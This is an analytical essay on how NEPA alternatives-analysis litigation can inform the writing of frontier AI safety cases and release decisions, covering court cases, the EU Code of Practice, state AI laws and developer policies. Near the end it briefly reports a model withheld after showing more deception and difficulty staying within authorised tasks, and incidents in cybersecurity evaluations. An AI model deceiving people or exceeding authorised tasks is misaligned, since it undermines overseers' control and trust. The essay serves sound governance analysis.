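# What environmental alternatives-analysis litigation teaches about documenting AI safety cases

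## What are an alternatives analysis and an AI safety case, and how can each become a formality?

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a United States law in force since 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions before taking them. The study normally includes an alternatives analysis, which compares the proposal with other ways of acting, including not acting. Opponents of a project can challenge the study in court, so for more than fifty years judges have had to decide whether agencies considered the alternatives or only listed them.

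Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to take an interest in a related document, the safety case. In a safety case, the writers argue step by step, citing evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. A developer may prepare one before releasing a frontier AI model, which is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. The developer also has to choose whether to offer the model to everyone, open it to a small group first, wait, or keep it back.

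Whoever writes an alternatives analysis or an AI safety case usually wants the proposal to go ahead, and that proposal exists before the writing starts. Since 2023, NEPA has required agencies to let companies that apply for permits draft the environmental documents themselves, under procedures such as those in the Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). A document written under these conditions can meet every formal requirement without influencing the choice.

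### What an agency must write

NEPA applies to over 100,000 federal actions a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). Historically, 95% or more of them have fallen under a categorical exclusion, a class of action that an agency has found normally has no significant effect. About 4% have led to an environmental assessment, a shorter document used to determine whether the effects will be significant, and 1% or less have led to a full environmental impact statement (EIS).

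The EIS is the "detailed statement" required by the U.S. Code's *Congressional declaration of national environmental policy* and the section after it. In it, the responsible official must cover the foreseeable environmental effects, the project's unavoidable adverse effects, the alternatives, the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of federal resources.

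For its first half-century, the law described the alternatives an agency had to cover only as "alternatives to the proposed action". Congress replaced that wording on 3 June 2023. An agency must now describe "a reasonable range of alternatives to the proposed agency action", and every option in that range must be "technically and economically feasible" and serve the proposal's "purpose and need". Where there is a no-action alternative, the option of not carrying out the proposal, the agency must also analyse any environmental harm that option would cause.

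Each condition shortens the list of alternatives. An agency that has to cover only a reasonable range can leave out remote possibilities, and the feasibility test removes options that nobody could build or pay for. The purpose-and-need condition probably excludes the most, because the agency itself writes the statement of what the proposal is for. A transport agency that defines its purpose as building a four-lane road, rather than moving commuters, rules out a railway before any analysis begins. When a private company applies for a permit, the Department of the Interior lets the applicant's goals inform the purpose and need. Commenters objected that this would exclude legitimate alternatives. The Department replied that officials must consider the applicant's goals but need not adopt them.

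The Interior Department's handbook now encourages its bureaus to include a no-action alternative but does not require even that, on the ground that an EIS already describes every effect as a change from present conditions. That reasoning holds when conditions would stay the same without the project. Often they would change anyway, and a comparison with present conditions then attributes those changes, good or bad, to the project.

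### From the first notice to the decision

In the traditional sequence, an agency first gives notice that it intends to prepare an EIS and then carries out scoping, where it decides which effects and alternatives to study. It then publishes a draft EIS. According to NASA's *What is an Environmental Impact Statement?*, the public has at least 45 days to comment on the draft. The agency answers the comments in a final EIS and waits at least 30 days before issuing a record of decision, which announces its choice and the reasons for it. Those reasons can include cost, technical feasibility and the agency's mission as well as the environment.

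The draft stage matters most for alternatives because outsiders see the options while the agency can still change them. But the draft requirement came from regulations rather than the statute. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body that NEPA created, issued those regulations on President Carter's orders. CEQ (1978) gave them three aims: less paperwork, less delay and better decisions.

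The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) regulations no longer exist. President Trump revoked Carter's order on 20 January 2025, and CEQ concluded that without the order it might have no power to bind other agencies. CEQ's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), an interim rule of 25 February 2025, removed the regulations effective 11 April 2025. CEQ's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the final rule, confirmed the removal without changes on 8 January 2026.

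Agencies now write their own procedures based on the statute alone. The statute still requires them to invite public comment, including on alternatives, when they announce an EIS, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) explains. It also limits the length of the EIS. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* reports that the agencies' new procedures generally make publishing a draft optional. The public can therefore still propose alternatives at the start, but may not learn how the agency assessed them until the EIS is final.

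### A process and not a result

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) shows how little NEPA demands of the decision itself. A company wanted to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service prepared an EIS of almost 150 pages with 12 appendices and compared five levels of development, from no action to a 16-lift ski area for 10,500 skiers at a time. It recommended the second-highest level, for 8,200 skiers.

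The no-action alternative in that EIS revealed a problem that a comparison with the valley's then-clean air would have hidden. Private building in the valley was likely regardless of what the Forest Service decided, and the analysts predicted that, without countermeasures, smoke and traffic would push air quality below state standards even with no resort.

In response to the draft, the state's Department of Game warned that the mule deer herd, which it put at more than 30,000 animals in the area most affected, could shrink by over half. The Forest Service estimated a possible loss of 15 percent. It summarised the state's view in the EIS and went ahead, and four organisations challenged the decision. An appeals court agreed with them and held that the agency had to develop measures against the damage before it granted a permit.

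All nine justices disagreed. They held that NEPA "does not mandate particular results, but simply prescribes the necessary process". The law prohibits "uninformed" action but not "unwise" action, so once the Forest Service had properly studied the harm, it could have approved the resort despite the loss of "even 100 percent of the mule deer herd".

The Court thought the process was useful because an agency that has to study the consequences learns of them before it has committed its money, and publication gives other public bodies time to prepare. The Court added that these procedures are "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision", but it gave no data to support this claim about how officials behave.

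The prospect of a lawsuit discourages an agency from treating the analysis as a formality. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on challenges to federal agencies, judges can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". They normally look only at the administrative record, which is the material the agency had when it decided. The Congressional Research Service lists the usual grounds: the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise. On alternatives, judges look for a reasonable range and for reasons why the agency accepted or rejected each option. An agency is vulnerable in court if it considers no alternatives and cannot explain why those the public proposed would not work. Beyond that it has wide latitude, and even more since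 the Supreme Court called for "substantial deference" in Seven County, a 2025 case about a railway. Fewer than 1% of actions under NEPA end up in court.

### What goes into a safety case

Safety cases come from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies once assured safety by following fixed design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because a company could obey every rule without examining whether its plant was safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to AI. It divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

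Their worked sketch concerns a large language model that anyone with a free account can use. In shortened form it runs as follows.

- **Objective:** the model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which here means a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
- **Argument:** the model is not capable enough to cause such an event, even if it tries. This breaks down into smaller claims, each of them that the model stays below a particular line of dangerous capability.
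- **Evidence:** test results, a report by outside testers who tried to draw out harmful behaviour, the experts' reasons for drawing the lines where they did, and a forecast of how far later improvements could raise the model's abilities.
- **Scope:** this model, with this form of access and this monitoring, until improvements use up a stated safety margin. After that the developer must prepare a new case.

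A reader can challenge any step in the argument. For example, the testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability, in which case a low score proves little. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a specific doubt like this, which would undermine a step in the argument if it were true. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness.

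Unlike other documents around a release, a safety case must present an argument that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting. A system card, which a developer publishes alongside a model, describes the model's abilities, test results and safeguards. Many of those results could serve as evidence in a safety case, but a developer can publish them all without arguing that they show the model is safe enough. "Risk report" is a looser term for a developer's account of the dangers its models pose and what it is doing about them. Such a report may cover several models at once, and it is a safety case only if it includes that argument for a particular system and setting. The release decision is separate, since the people who make it may find the safety case sound and still choose to wait. In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, a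 reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to the people who decide, such as a board or a regulator.

Safety cases have also been treated as a formality. Critics in older industries complain that safety cases give a false sense of assurance, since a good one is very hard to write and almost as hard to review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

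### Boilerplate, strawmen and reasons after the fact

Boilerplate is text reused from other documents that has little to do with the current case. An agency might paste three pages on wetlands from a pipeline study into the EIS for a solar farm in the desert. An AI developer might file the same paragraph on the drawbacks of staged access for every model it releases, changing only the model's name. Carter's order, which the Council on Environmental Quality quotes, already called on agencies to cut "the accumulation of extraneous background data".

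A strawman alternative is an option that a writer lists only to reject it. A highway agency might compare its preferred route with a tunnel that would cost ten times the budget. An AI developer might compare general release with never releasing the model, and leave out the option of giving vetted testers a month of access.

The 2023 feasibility test should rule out the tunnel, but it helps less with a subtler problem, where an agency studies only its own plan and the no-action alternative. Taking no action hardly ever meets a proposal's purpose and need, so the agency's plan will almost always look better. Courts have still found those two alternatives sufficient in some cases. Sometimes there really was no third option worth studying, but nobody can tell that from the number of alternatives listed.

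Post-hoc rationalisation means justifying a decision afterwards with a reason that was not the original one. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar problem in Sierra Club v. Bosworth, where a federal appeals court found that the Forest Service had gathered data only to justify a categorical exclusion for clearing and burning forest land, not to assess it. In an AI company, executives might choose a launch date to match a competitor, and staff might write a month later that the company had rejected delay because users urgently needed the new model.

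Readers detect these faults in different ways. They can find boilerplate by comparing two documents. To spot a strawman, they have to know the field well enough to notice which option is missing. A reason devised after the decision may be true, relevant and well argued, and a polished final document will not show that it came later.

### Why a safety case can leave out the other options

A developer can avoid all three faults in describing its options by describing none. The definition of a safety case allows this, because the top-level claim is about one system in one setting.

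Suppose general release would carry a risk of eight in a hundred million per year, which is below the threshold of one in ten million in the sketch above. Suppose also that opening the model only to vetted users for the first three months would reduce the risk to one in a hundred million and cost the company very little. Both options meet the threshold. The safety case for general release can be honest, complete and accurate, yet its readers would never learn that an option with an eighth of the risk had been available. A reviewer whose job is to check the argument would have no reason to ask about other options.

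Developers also have practical reasons to assess only one option. A safety case's argument depends on its scope, so a different form of access would require different assumptions about users and safeguards, and in effect a second safety case. A company in a hurry will write only one. It could choose a more demanding objective, such as showing that no feasible option carries much less risk, and would then have to include the alternatives as evidence. But the developer largely chooses the objective unless a regulator does.

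NEPA has the opposite gap. The Forest Service had to compare five versions of Sandy Butte but didn't have to show that any of them was safe for the deer. A developer with a safety case only has to show that its chosen release is safe enough. Requiring it to compare that release with alternatives as well would put the rejected options on paper, but the developer could then write about them insincerely.

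## What must AI developers now say about the options they rejected?

None of the main laws on frontier AI appears to require a developer to compare the release it chose with the ones it rejected. Those laws and companies' own policies mostly require the developer to justify its choice or describe how it decided.

A company that opens a new model to everyone on the first day might justify the decision by saying that the model scored below a dangerous level of capability in tests. It might describe how it made the decision by saying that a safety committee reviewed the scores on Monday and the chief executive approved the launch on Tuesday. Both statements can be true and complete without mentioning that, a week earlier, an engineer had proposed limiting access to vetted users for the first three months. That proposal would come to light only if the company compared the launch with the alternatives.

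### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which in practice means frontier models. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025), in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, spell those duties out. Companies choose whether to sign. A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, although following the Code is not conclusive proof. It must prepare a Safety and Security Model Report and normally give it to the regulator, the European AI Office, by the time the model goes on the market. These are the clauses that bear most directly on a release decision:

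| Measure | What the developer must do | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable; otherwise withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess | Rule of conduct |
| 7.1(3) | Describe the versions on offer or in use, including differences in their risks and safeguards | Comparison among versions the developer chose |
| 7.2(1) | Justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin | Justification |
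| 7.2(2) | State the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail | Limits of the justification |
| 7.2(3) | Describe how it decided to proceed, including whether outsiders had any influence | Description of the decision |
| 7.3(1)(d) | Compare the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's full abilities drawn out | Comparison with an unprotected model |
| 7.3(3)(d) | Justify any substitute for a security measure that the Code lists | Justification against a named option |
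| 10.1 | Keep track of key decisions, and of reasons for relying on particular methods | Description and justification, on request |

Measure 7.2, headed "Reasons for proceeding", is the closest counterpart to an agency's record of decision. It requires the developer to explain why the risks of its plan are acceptable, but not why it chose that plan over another. A developer that rejected vetted access, which carried an eighth of the risk of general release, could satisfy the first part by showing that general release meets the threshold with a margin. The second part is more demanding because it requires the developer to write down likely defeaters before anyone else finds them.

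The description of how the developer decided could be very thin, naming only the committee, the date and the outside testers consulted. The AI Office could press for more, since the Code calls for a purposive reading focused on assessing and reducing risk, and it is hard to describe a choice properly without mentioning the alternatives. That legal argument seems reasonable to me, but the text does not settle it, because outside input is the only thing the measure specifically requires the description to cover.

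If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver its full report up to 15 business days late. It must still send an interim report without delay, and that report must include its reasons for proceeding.

Measure 4.2 does mention other release options, including withholding a model and restricting it through licences. But a developer has to consider them only if it finds that the risks under its first plan are unacceptable or soon will be. The Code treats staged access similarly. Measure 5.1 gives it as an example of a safety mitigation. A developer might start with vetted users, widen access as monitoring results come in, and hold back the downloadable parameters at first. A developer's report must describe every mitigation it has implemented, including staged access, but a developer that opens the model to everyone at once does not have to explain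 why it did not stage access.

The comparison in Measure 7.3, between a protected model and an unprotected one, shows how heavily the developer relies on its safeguards. Almost any safeguards will look good compared with none, so it doesn't show whether a different option would have been better. Similarly, engineers who compare a dam with the same dam minus its spillway learn how much depends on the spillway, but not whether a smaller dam would have been better.

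The Code's security provisions come closer to an alternatives analysis. Its appendices list specific protections, and a developer that departs from one must adopt a substitute and justify it. Because the Code supplies the list, the developer cannot leave out the option it rejected. But the developer only has to show that the substitute achieves the same objective, and the Code has no comparable list of release options.

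Measure 10.1 may be the broadest requirement. The choice between general and staged release probably counts as a "key decision", since the Code names staging as a mitigation. However, companies can keep this information in scattered places and compile it when the AI Office asks. They have to publish even less. If they must publish a summary of a Model Report, it must describe the risk results and safeguards at a high level, but the Code does not expressly require it to include the reasons for proceeding.

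The wording of the AI Act's annexes is closer to a requirement to discuss alternatives. Annex XI requires developers of general-purpose models to document their key design choices, with the rationale and assumptions behind them. Annex IV, which covers high-risk AI systems, also requires documentation of decisions about trade-offs between technical solutions, and a trade-off implies that there was a second option. But these duties concern how engineers built a model or system, such as the training method they used. A company could meet them without discussing when to release the model or system, or to whom.

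### State laws and federal proposals

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Center Forward (2026) summarises it as requiring developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents. Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. Among other things, the framework must cover how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. This describes deployment decisions in general, so a company can write it before it faces any particular one.

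This gap is unsurprising given the design of SB 53. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that legislators wanted more evidence about AI risks before they settled on firmer rules. The law therefore leaves companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. A company that has never compared release options can leave that comparison out of its risk management. Much of the law also codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

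New York and Illinois have built on the same model. Gluck (2025), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, found many similarities between the two bills while New York's was awaiting the governor's signature. Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, adds an independent audit of safety practices. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, says the three laws look deliberately coordinated. Their core shared requirement, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, is that developers implement and publish safety frameworks.

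Two federal proposals from June 2026 would write that core into federal law. OpenAI's blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed, would codify the state laws and bar states from making their own. Two days after the blueprint appeared, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Dunne reads the draft as an attempt to make the state regime federal, with additions. If the documentation duties come from the state laws, Congress itself would have to add any duty to compare release options.

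### What the companies' own policies require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest version on 2 December. The policy commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and if so why.

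The benefits of a release depend on the alternative it is compared with. Almost any release brings large benefits compared with closing the company, but compared with three months of vetted access, general release adds only what the remaining users gain in that time. Anthropic's February 2026 report discussed benefits under the heading "Benefits from Anthropic's operating as a frontier AI company", and *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section with the same title in the August report. The heading suggests a comparison with closing the company, much like an EIS in which the agency studies only its own plan and the no-action alternative. However, the February section also covers how Anthropic prioritises especially beneficial deployments.

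A more revealing table elsewhere in the policy lists Anthropic's own plan for each dangerous capability beside the more ambitious measures it recommends for the whole industry. One row concerns models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons. Anthropic plans to apply its existing protections, or stronger ones, to more kinds of use, and to share warnings with policymakers. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would gain little from such models. Making that argument would probably require much tighter security against model theft.

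Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations unilaterally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the main reason is that if one company slowed down by itself, less careful rivals could set the pace. Anthropic has thus published both a more cautious option and its reason for not committing to it. Its Risk Reports must also discuss, where relevant, whether the company meets the stricter standard. However, these comparisons cover safeguards in general and do not show what else the company considered for a particular launch.

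The policy also covers delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such arguments and its own protections fall short of theirs. In other situations it would "strongly consider" pausing. The policy requires a later review of certain decisions to use models internally, including how the company made them and whether they still look reasonable given new information. But the company doesn't have to explain in writing each time it considers a delay and rejects it.

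Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards for a proposed deployment. The group can recommend going ahead, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest stronger ones or different deployment conditions. As under Measure 4.2 of the European Code, other options are considered when the proposed one fails. Constantin reported in August 2026 that a new version of the Preparedness Framework was on the way (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In May 2026, OpenAI also published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices match California's act and the European Code. Its headings closely follow the Code's sequence, from identifying a risk to deciding whether it is acceptable.

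Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, once a model reaches a capability level that could enable severe harm, the company reviews a safety case before launching the model externally. As with any safety case, the reviewers can approve the launch without a written account of the other options.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and says it is working on a framework to codify the practice. During training, the obvious alternative is to stop or change the run, and the company does not yet have a finished model that it is eager to sell.

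### Decisions to hold a model back

The most informative release document of 2026 may be Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April. Anthropic decided against general release and gave access to partners that maintain important software infrastructure, to use only for cybersecurity work. It explained that the model could independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Those skills help defenders, but wide access could also speed up attacks. Anthropic adds in a footnote that its scaling policy did not require the restriction.

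The card therefore names a rejected option and the reason for rejecting it. Anthropic's wish to strengthen cyber defence also explains why it did not keep the model entirely to itself. But the overview of the decision does not discuss intermediate options, such as a larger group of vetted users or general access with the cyber abilities blocked. Elsewhere, the account includes a risk estimate for the rejected option, which shows what a fuller comparison might look like. Anthropic judged that the catastrophic risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would be low even after a general release, though it was far from certain of this. This estimate does not cover cyberattacks, which were the company's main worry.

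A developer can hold a model back from the public and still use it internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covers an unreleased model that Anthropic described in its August Risk Report. The company had no current plans to release the model externally but was using it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include a section on how it reviews models before internal deployment. For a model like this, "no release" covers several options, from not using it at all to giving thousands of automated agents access to the company's systems.

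The same report shows the value of making a company revisit its earlier statements. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed an 11-month gap in its bioweapon filters and downgraded its February assessment. The scaling policy requires each Risk Report to address noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous one.

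For ordinary launches, developers publish less about the options they rejected. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that it holds its judgement on biological risk "with some uncertainty" and is deploying the model with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, Fable 5. Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. These statements are candid about the risks of the option Anthropic chose. To judge that choice, a reader would also need to know what stronger safeguards or a later launch would have achieved, and what drawbacks each would have had.

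On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model had capabilities at the "Critical" level defined in its own policy, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It slowed the release. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that the model did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. Figures like that are useful in a comparison because they show what the company was prepared to give up for the safer option.

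In a later decision that went further, OpenAI shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on 28 September 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Non-release was a real option here, since OpenAI chose it even though it had already planned the launch.

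Anthropic has also delayed work before there was a model to release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026 that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Separately, the company paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models train, for several weeks while it built a monitoring system. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that most of this training has resumed, but some high-risk environments must wait for a manual review or an updated monitor. Outsiders can learn from those conditions what the pause was for and what would end it.

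Most of these examples come from decisions in which a company chose caution, which probably makes the public record look better than it is. A company that cancels a launch has to tell customers and investors something, but a company that considers a delay and then launches on time need not mention it. The European Code does little to correct this. A developer must produce a Model Report when it places a model on the market, so it need not write one for a model it shelves. The AI Office could still ask for the company's record of key decisions, but the shelving would appear there only if the company considered it a key decision and recorded it.

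## How do courts tell a real alternative from a strawman?

A judge can see how an environmental impact statement describes the project's purpose and which alternatives that description leaves open, but not whether its writers took the rejected alternatives seriously. In *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an agency must answer three questions in order: what the project is for, which alternatives are reasonable given that purpose, and how closely to study each one. A mistake in the first answer undermines the other two. An agency can exclude every good alternative by writing a purpose that none of them meets, without having to invent bad ones.

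The federal courts of appeals disagree about how far an agency may adopt the goal of the company or city that wants a permit. The Supreme Court could have settled the question in the early 1990s, but it declined to hear the leading case, which was about an airport in Ohio.

### The Toledo airport

*Defining the Scope of Alternatives in an EIS After Citizens Against Burlington* (Kirsch and Rippy, 1991) describes a lawsuit over a plan by Burlington Air Express, a cargo carrier, to move its operations from Fort Wayne, Indiana, to Toledo. Toledo's port authority, which expected the move to bring more than 1,000 jobs, proposed to lengthen a runway and add facilities at the airport. It needed approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and also asked the FAA for money. The FAA studied two options in depth, the proposed expansion and no action. Opponents sued because the FAA had not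 studied leaving Burlington in Fort Wayne.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the FAA's study in Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey (1991). Judge Clarence Thomas wrote that an alternative is reasonable only if it would achieve the goal of the federal action. The agency chooses the goal, and judges accept it if it is reasonable. The goal may not be so narrow that only one option would achieve it, or so broad that an infinite number would. Congress had told the FAA to encourage cargo hubs but had not asked it to decide where airports should go. Thomas concluded that the FAA could base its goal on Toledo's reasons for wanting a hub, and that keeping Burlington in Fort Wayne would do nothing for Toledo.

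The opponents wanted the FAA to study other ways of achieving the project's "general goal", a phrase from an earlier Seventh Circuit case. Thomas asked how anyone could tell general goals from specific ones, and who would decide. The question is fair, because the Toledo project could be described as moving freight, moving freight by air, giving the Midwest a cargo hub or giving Toledo one, and each description produces a different list of alternatives. A judge who picks one of these descriptions is making transport policy. The FAA also had no power to order Burlington to stay in Fort Wayne.

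Judge James Buckley dissented on this point, objecting that the FAA had "simply accepted Burlington's 'Toledo-or-bust' position", although an agency should be sceptical when a project's main beneficiary says that only one plan will do. Under the majority's rule, a company could limit the study to its own plan and the option of no action by announcing that it would accept nothing else. The FAA could not make Burlington return to Fort Wayne, but it could refuse to approve the expansion, and to make that decision it needed to know whether Toledo was the only suitable airport.

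Kirsch and Rippy found another weakness in Thomas's opinion. In the EIS, the FAA had written about runway length, safety and its duty to help cargo hubs, and had mentioned economic growth only as a benefit of the project. Thomas introduced the goal of reviving Toledo's economy, so the court deferred to a goal that it had partly written.

One proposed solution is for agencies to state the need and the purpose separately. The need is whatever is lacking, described objectively, and the alternatives are different ways of meeting it. The purpose explains why the agency prefers one of them. If a region is short of electricity, the need is for electricity, and an agency considering a nuclear reactor must also study other sources. An agency that defines the need as electricity plus a stronger nuclear industry has already chosen the reactor. Separating need from purpose makes it easier to spot when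 an agency has defined the need to fit its preferred option, though somebody still has to decide how broadly to describe the need.

### The Sugar Creek dam

Six years later the Seventh Circuit expressly disagreed with Burlington. Marion, a city in southern Illinois, wanted to dam Sugar Creek to create a reservoir that would supply both the city and a neighbouring water district, which served 15,000 rural customers. The lake would flood about a square mile and a half of wetlands, woods, fields and farms. Marion needed a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers.

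The Corps first concluded that the dam would have no significant environmental effect, although it expected one lamprey species and one crayfish species to disappear from the creek. A trial judge cancelled the permit and pointed out that the Corps had never asked why the city and the district had to share a source. The Corps then prepared a full EIS, but again compared only single sources for both.

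The landowners who sued had an alternative in mind. Marion could connect to a pipeline from Rend Lake, an existing reservoir, and the water district could find its own supply. The pipeline already ran within seven miles of Marion's treatment plant, while the new lake would be twelve miles away.

The appeals court held that the general goal was to supply water to two users, not to supply it from one reservoir. It conceded that the Corps was "maybe, even probably" right about the single source. Two sources might cost far too much, but neither the Corps nor the public could know that until somebody checked. Marion pointed to statements in the EIS that two projects would cost more than one, but the court found no figures or concrete proposals behind them. The Corps could ignore the idea of separate sources only if the idea was absurd, and it was not.

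The two appeals courts differed over how much checking an agency must do when a project's sponsor says that nothing else will work. The agencies' roles do not explain why one won and the other lost, since both the FAA and the Corps were ruling on somebody else's project. The Corps had also stated its goal no more clearly than the FAA had, and the trial court had to "fill in the blanks" to work out what purpose the Corps had used.

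The Seventh Circuit announced a general goal but never really answered Thomas's question about who should choose it. Its ruling depends less on that choice than on an assumption that the Corps could have tested with a cost estimate for a pipeline. Examining that assumption is more useful for detecting strawmen than asking who should choose the goal, because the assumption is what eliminated the other alternatives. The court's approach was also slow. Eight years after Marion first proposed the dam, the city still had no new water supply, and the court said it regretted the delay.

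### A landfill with four purposes

Kaiser Eagle Mountain, a company with a disused iron mine near Joshua Tree National Park in California, wanted to turn the site into the country's largest landfill, which would take up to 20,000 tons of rubbish a day for 117 years. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) owned land around the mine, and Kaiser offered 2,846 acres elsewhere, plus a small payment, in exchange for 3,481 acres of that land.

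In *National Parks & Conservation Ass'n v. Bureau of Land Management* (9th Cir., amended 2010), the BLM had given the project four purposes: to meet Southern California's long-term need for landfill space, provide a long-term income, find a profitable use for the mine's by-products and guide the development of the old workers' town. The majority accepted the first as a proper aim for the BLM, but the other three were Kaiser's. The BLM would not receive the income and had no need to dispose of Kaiser's mine waste.

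Each added purpose can rule out more alternatives. A landfill elsewhere might serve the region just as well, but neither that nor sending less waste to landfills would use up Kaiser's by-products. The BLM considered both ideas but declined to study them in detail because they did not meet all the objectives. It did study six options, which were no action and five variations on the landfill, such as a smaller volume of waste, a different access road or deliveries only by rail. All five variations required at least part of the land exchange. The majority concluded that the BLM had drawn the purpose so narrowly "as to foreordain approval of the land exchange".

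In effect, the BLM treated the landfill as certain enough to exclude other options but too uncertain to affect the price of the land. Its appraiser ignored the project and valued the public parcels around the mine at about $77 an acre. A county sanitation district later agreed conditionally to buy the landfill property and its permits for over $8,800 an acre. The court ruled that the appraisal was also defective.

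Judge Stephen Trott, in dissent, made a strong case for the BLM. He argued that the law requires agencies to consider an applicant's goals, and that a private company's proposal can also benefit the public. The BLM had spent 12 pages documenting a shortage of landfill space in seven counties, without mentioning Kaiser's profits. A panel of university scientists and engineers thought the site could become one of the world's safest landfills. Trott described the project as "thwarted and defeated not by substance, but by interminable process" after 20 years, more than $50 million and a record of over 50,000 pages.

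Trott was right about the cost, but most of that work concerned the safety of one site, Eagle Mountain. More of it could not show whether the region had a better way to deal with its rubbish.

The Ninth Circuit considered its ruling consistent with Burlington and quoted Thomas's statement that agencies must consider what Congress authorised them to do. It also distinguished an earlier case in which it had accepted a purpose built around a private company's goals, because the Corps of Engineers' regulations at the time required the Corps to include them. Under the Interior Department's guidance, by contrast, BLM officials were not to confuse an applicant's purpose with their own. Interior's current procedures let an applicant's goals inform the statement of purpose, so a company in Kaiser's position would probably have a better argument today.

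### Options that are too alike, or all lean one way

Even when an agency states an acceptable purpose, it can fill its list with alternatives that offer no real choice. In 1997 the Forest Service gave the timber company Weyerhaeuser 4,362 acres around Huckleberry Mountain in Washington State in return for 30,253 acres, most of which the company had already logged. The Muckleshoot Indian Tribe, whose ancestors had used the mountain, challenged the exchange. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Muckleshoot Indian Tribe v. U.S. Forest Service* (1999), the agency had listed six alternatives but considered only three in the EIS: no action and two closely related versions of the exchange.

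The court found the range of alternatives inadequate. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Muckleshoot Indian Tribe v. U.S. Forest Serv* (1999) describes the two exchange options as "virtually identical". The court thought the agency should have examined other possibilities, including buying Weyerhaeuser's land outright and restricting what the company could do with the land it received, either of which could have changed what happened to the forest.

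Courts sometimes accept alternatives that are very similar. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit upheld an EIS for an experimental forest-thinning project in Oregon even though its two alternatives were virtually identical, according to Perkins Coie's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Analysis of Narrow Range of Alternatives in EIS* (2012). The court had first accepted the agency's statement of purpose. An experiment probably leaves fewer alternatives, since a plan that drops the treatment under study is no longer the same experiment.

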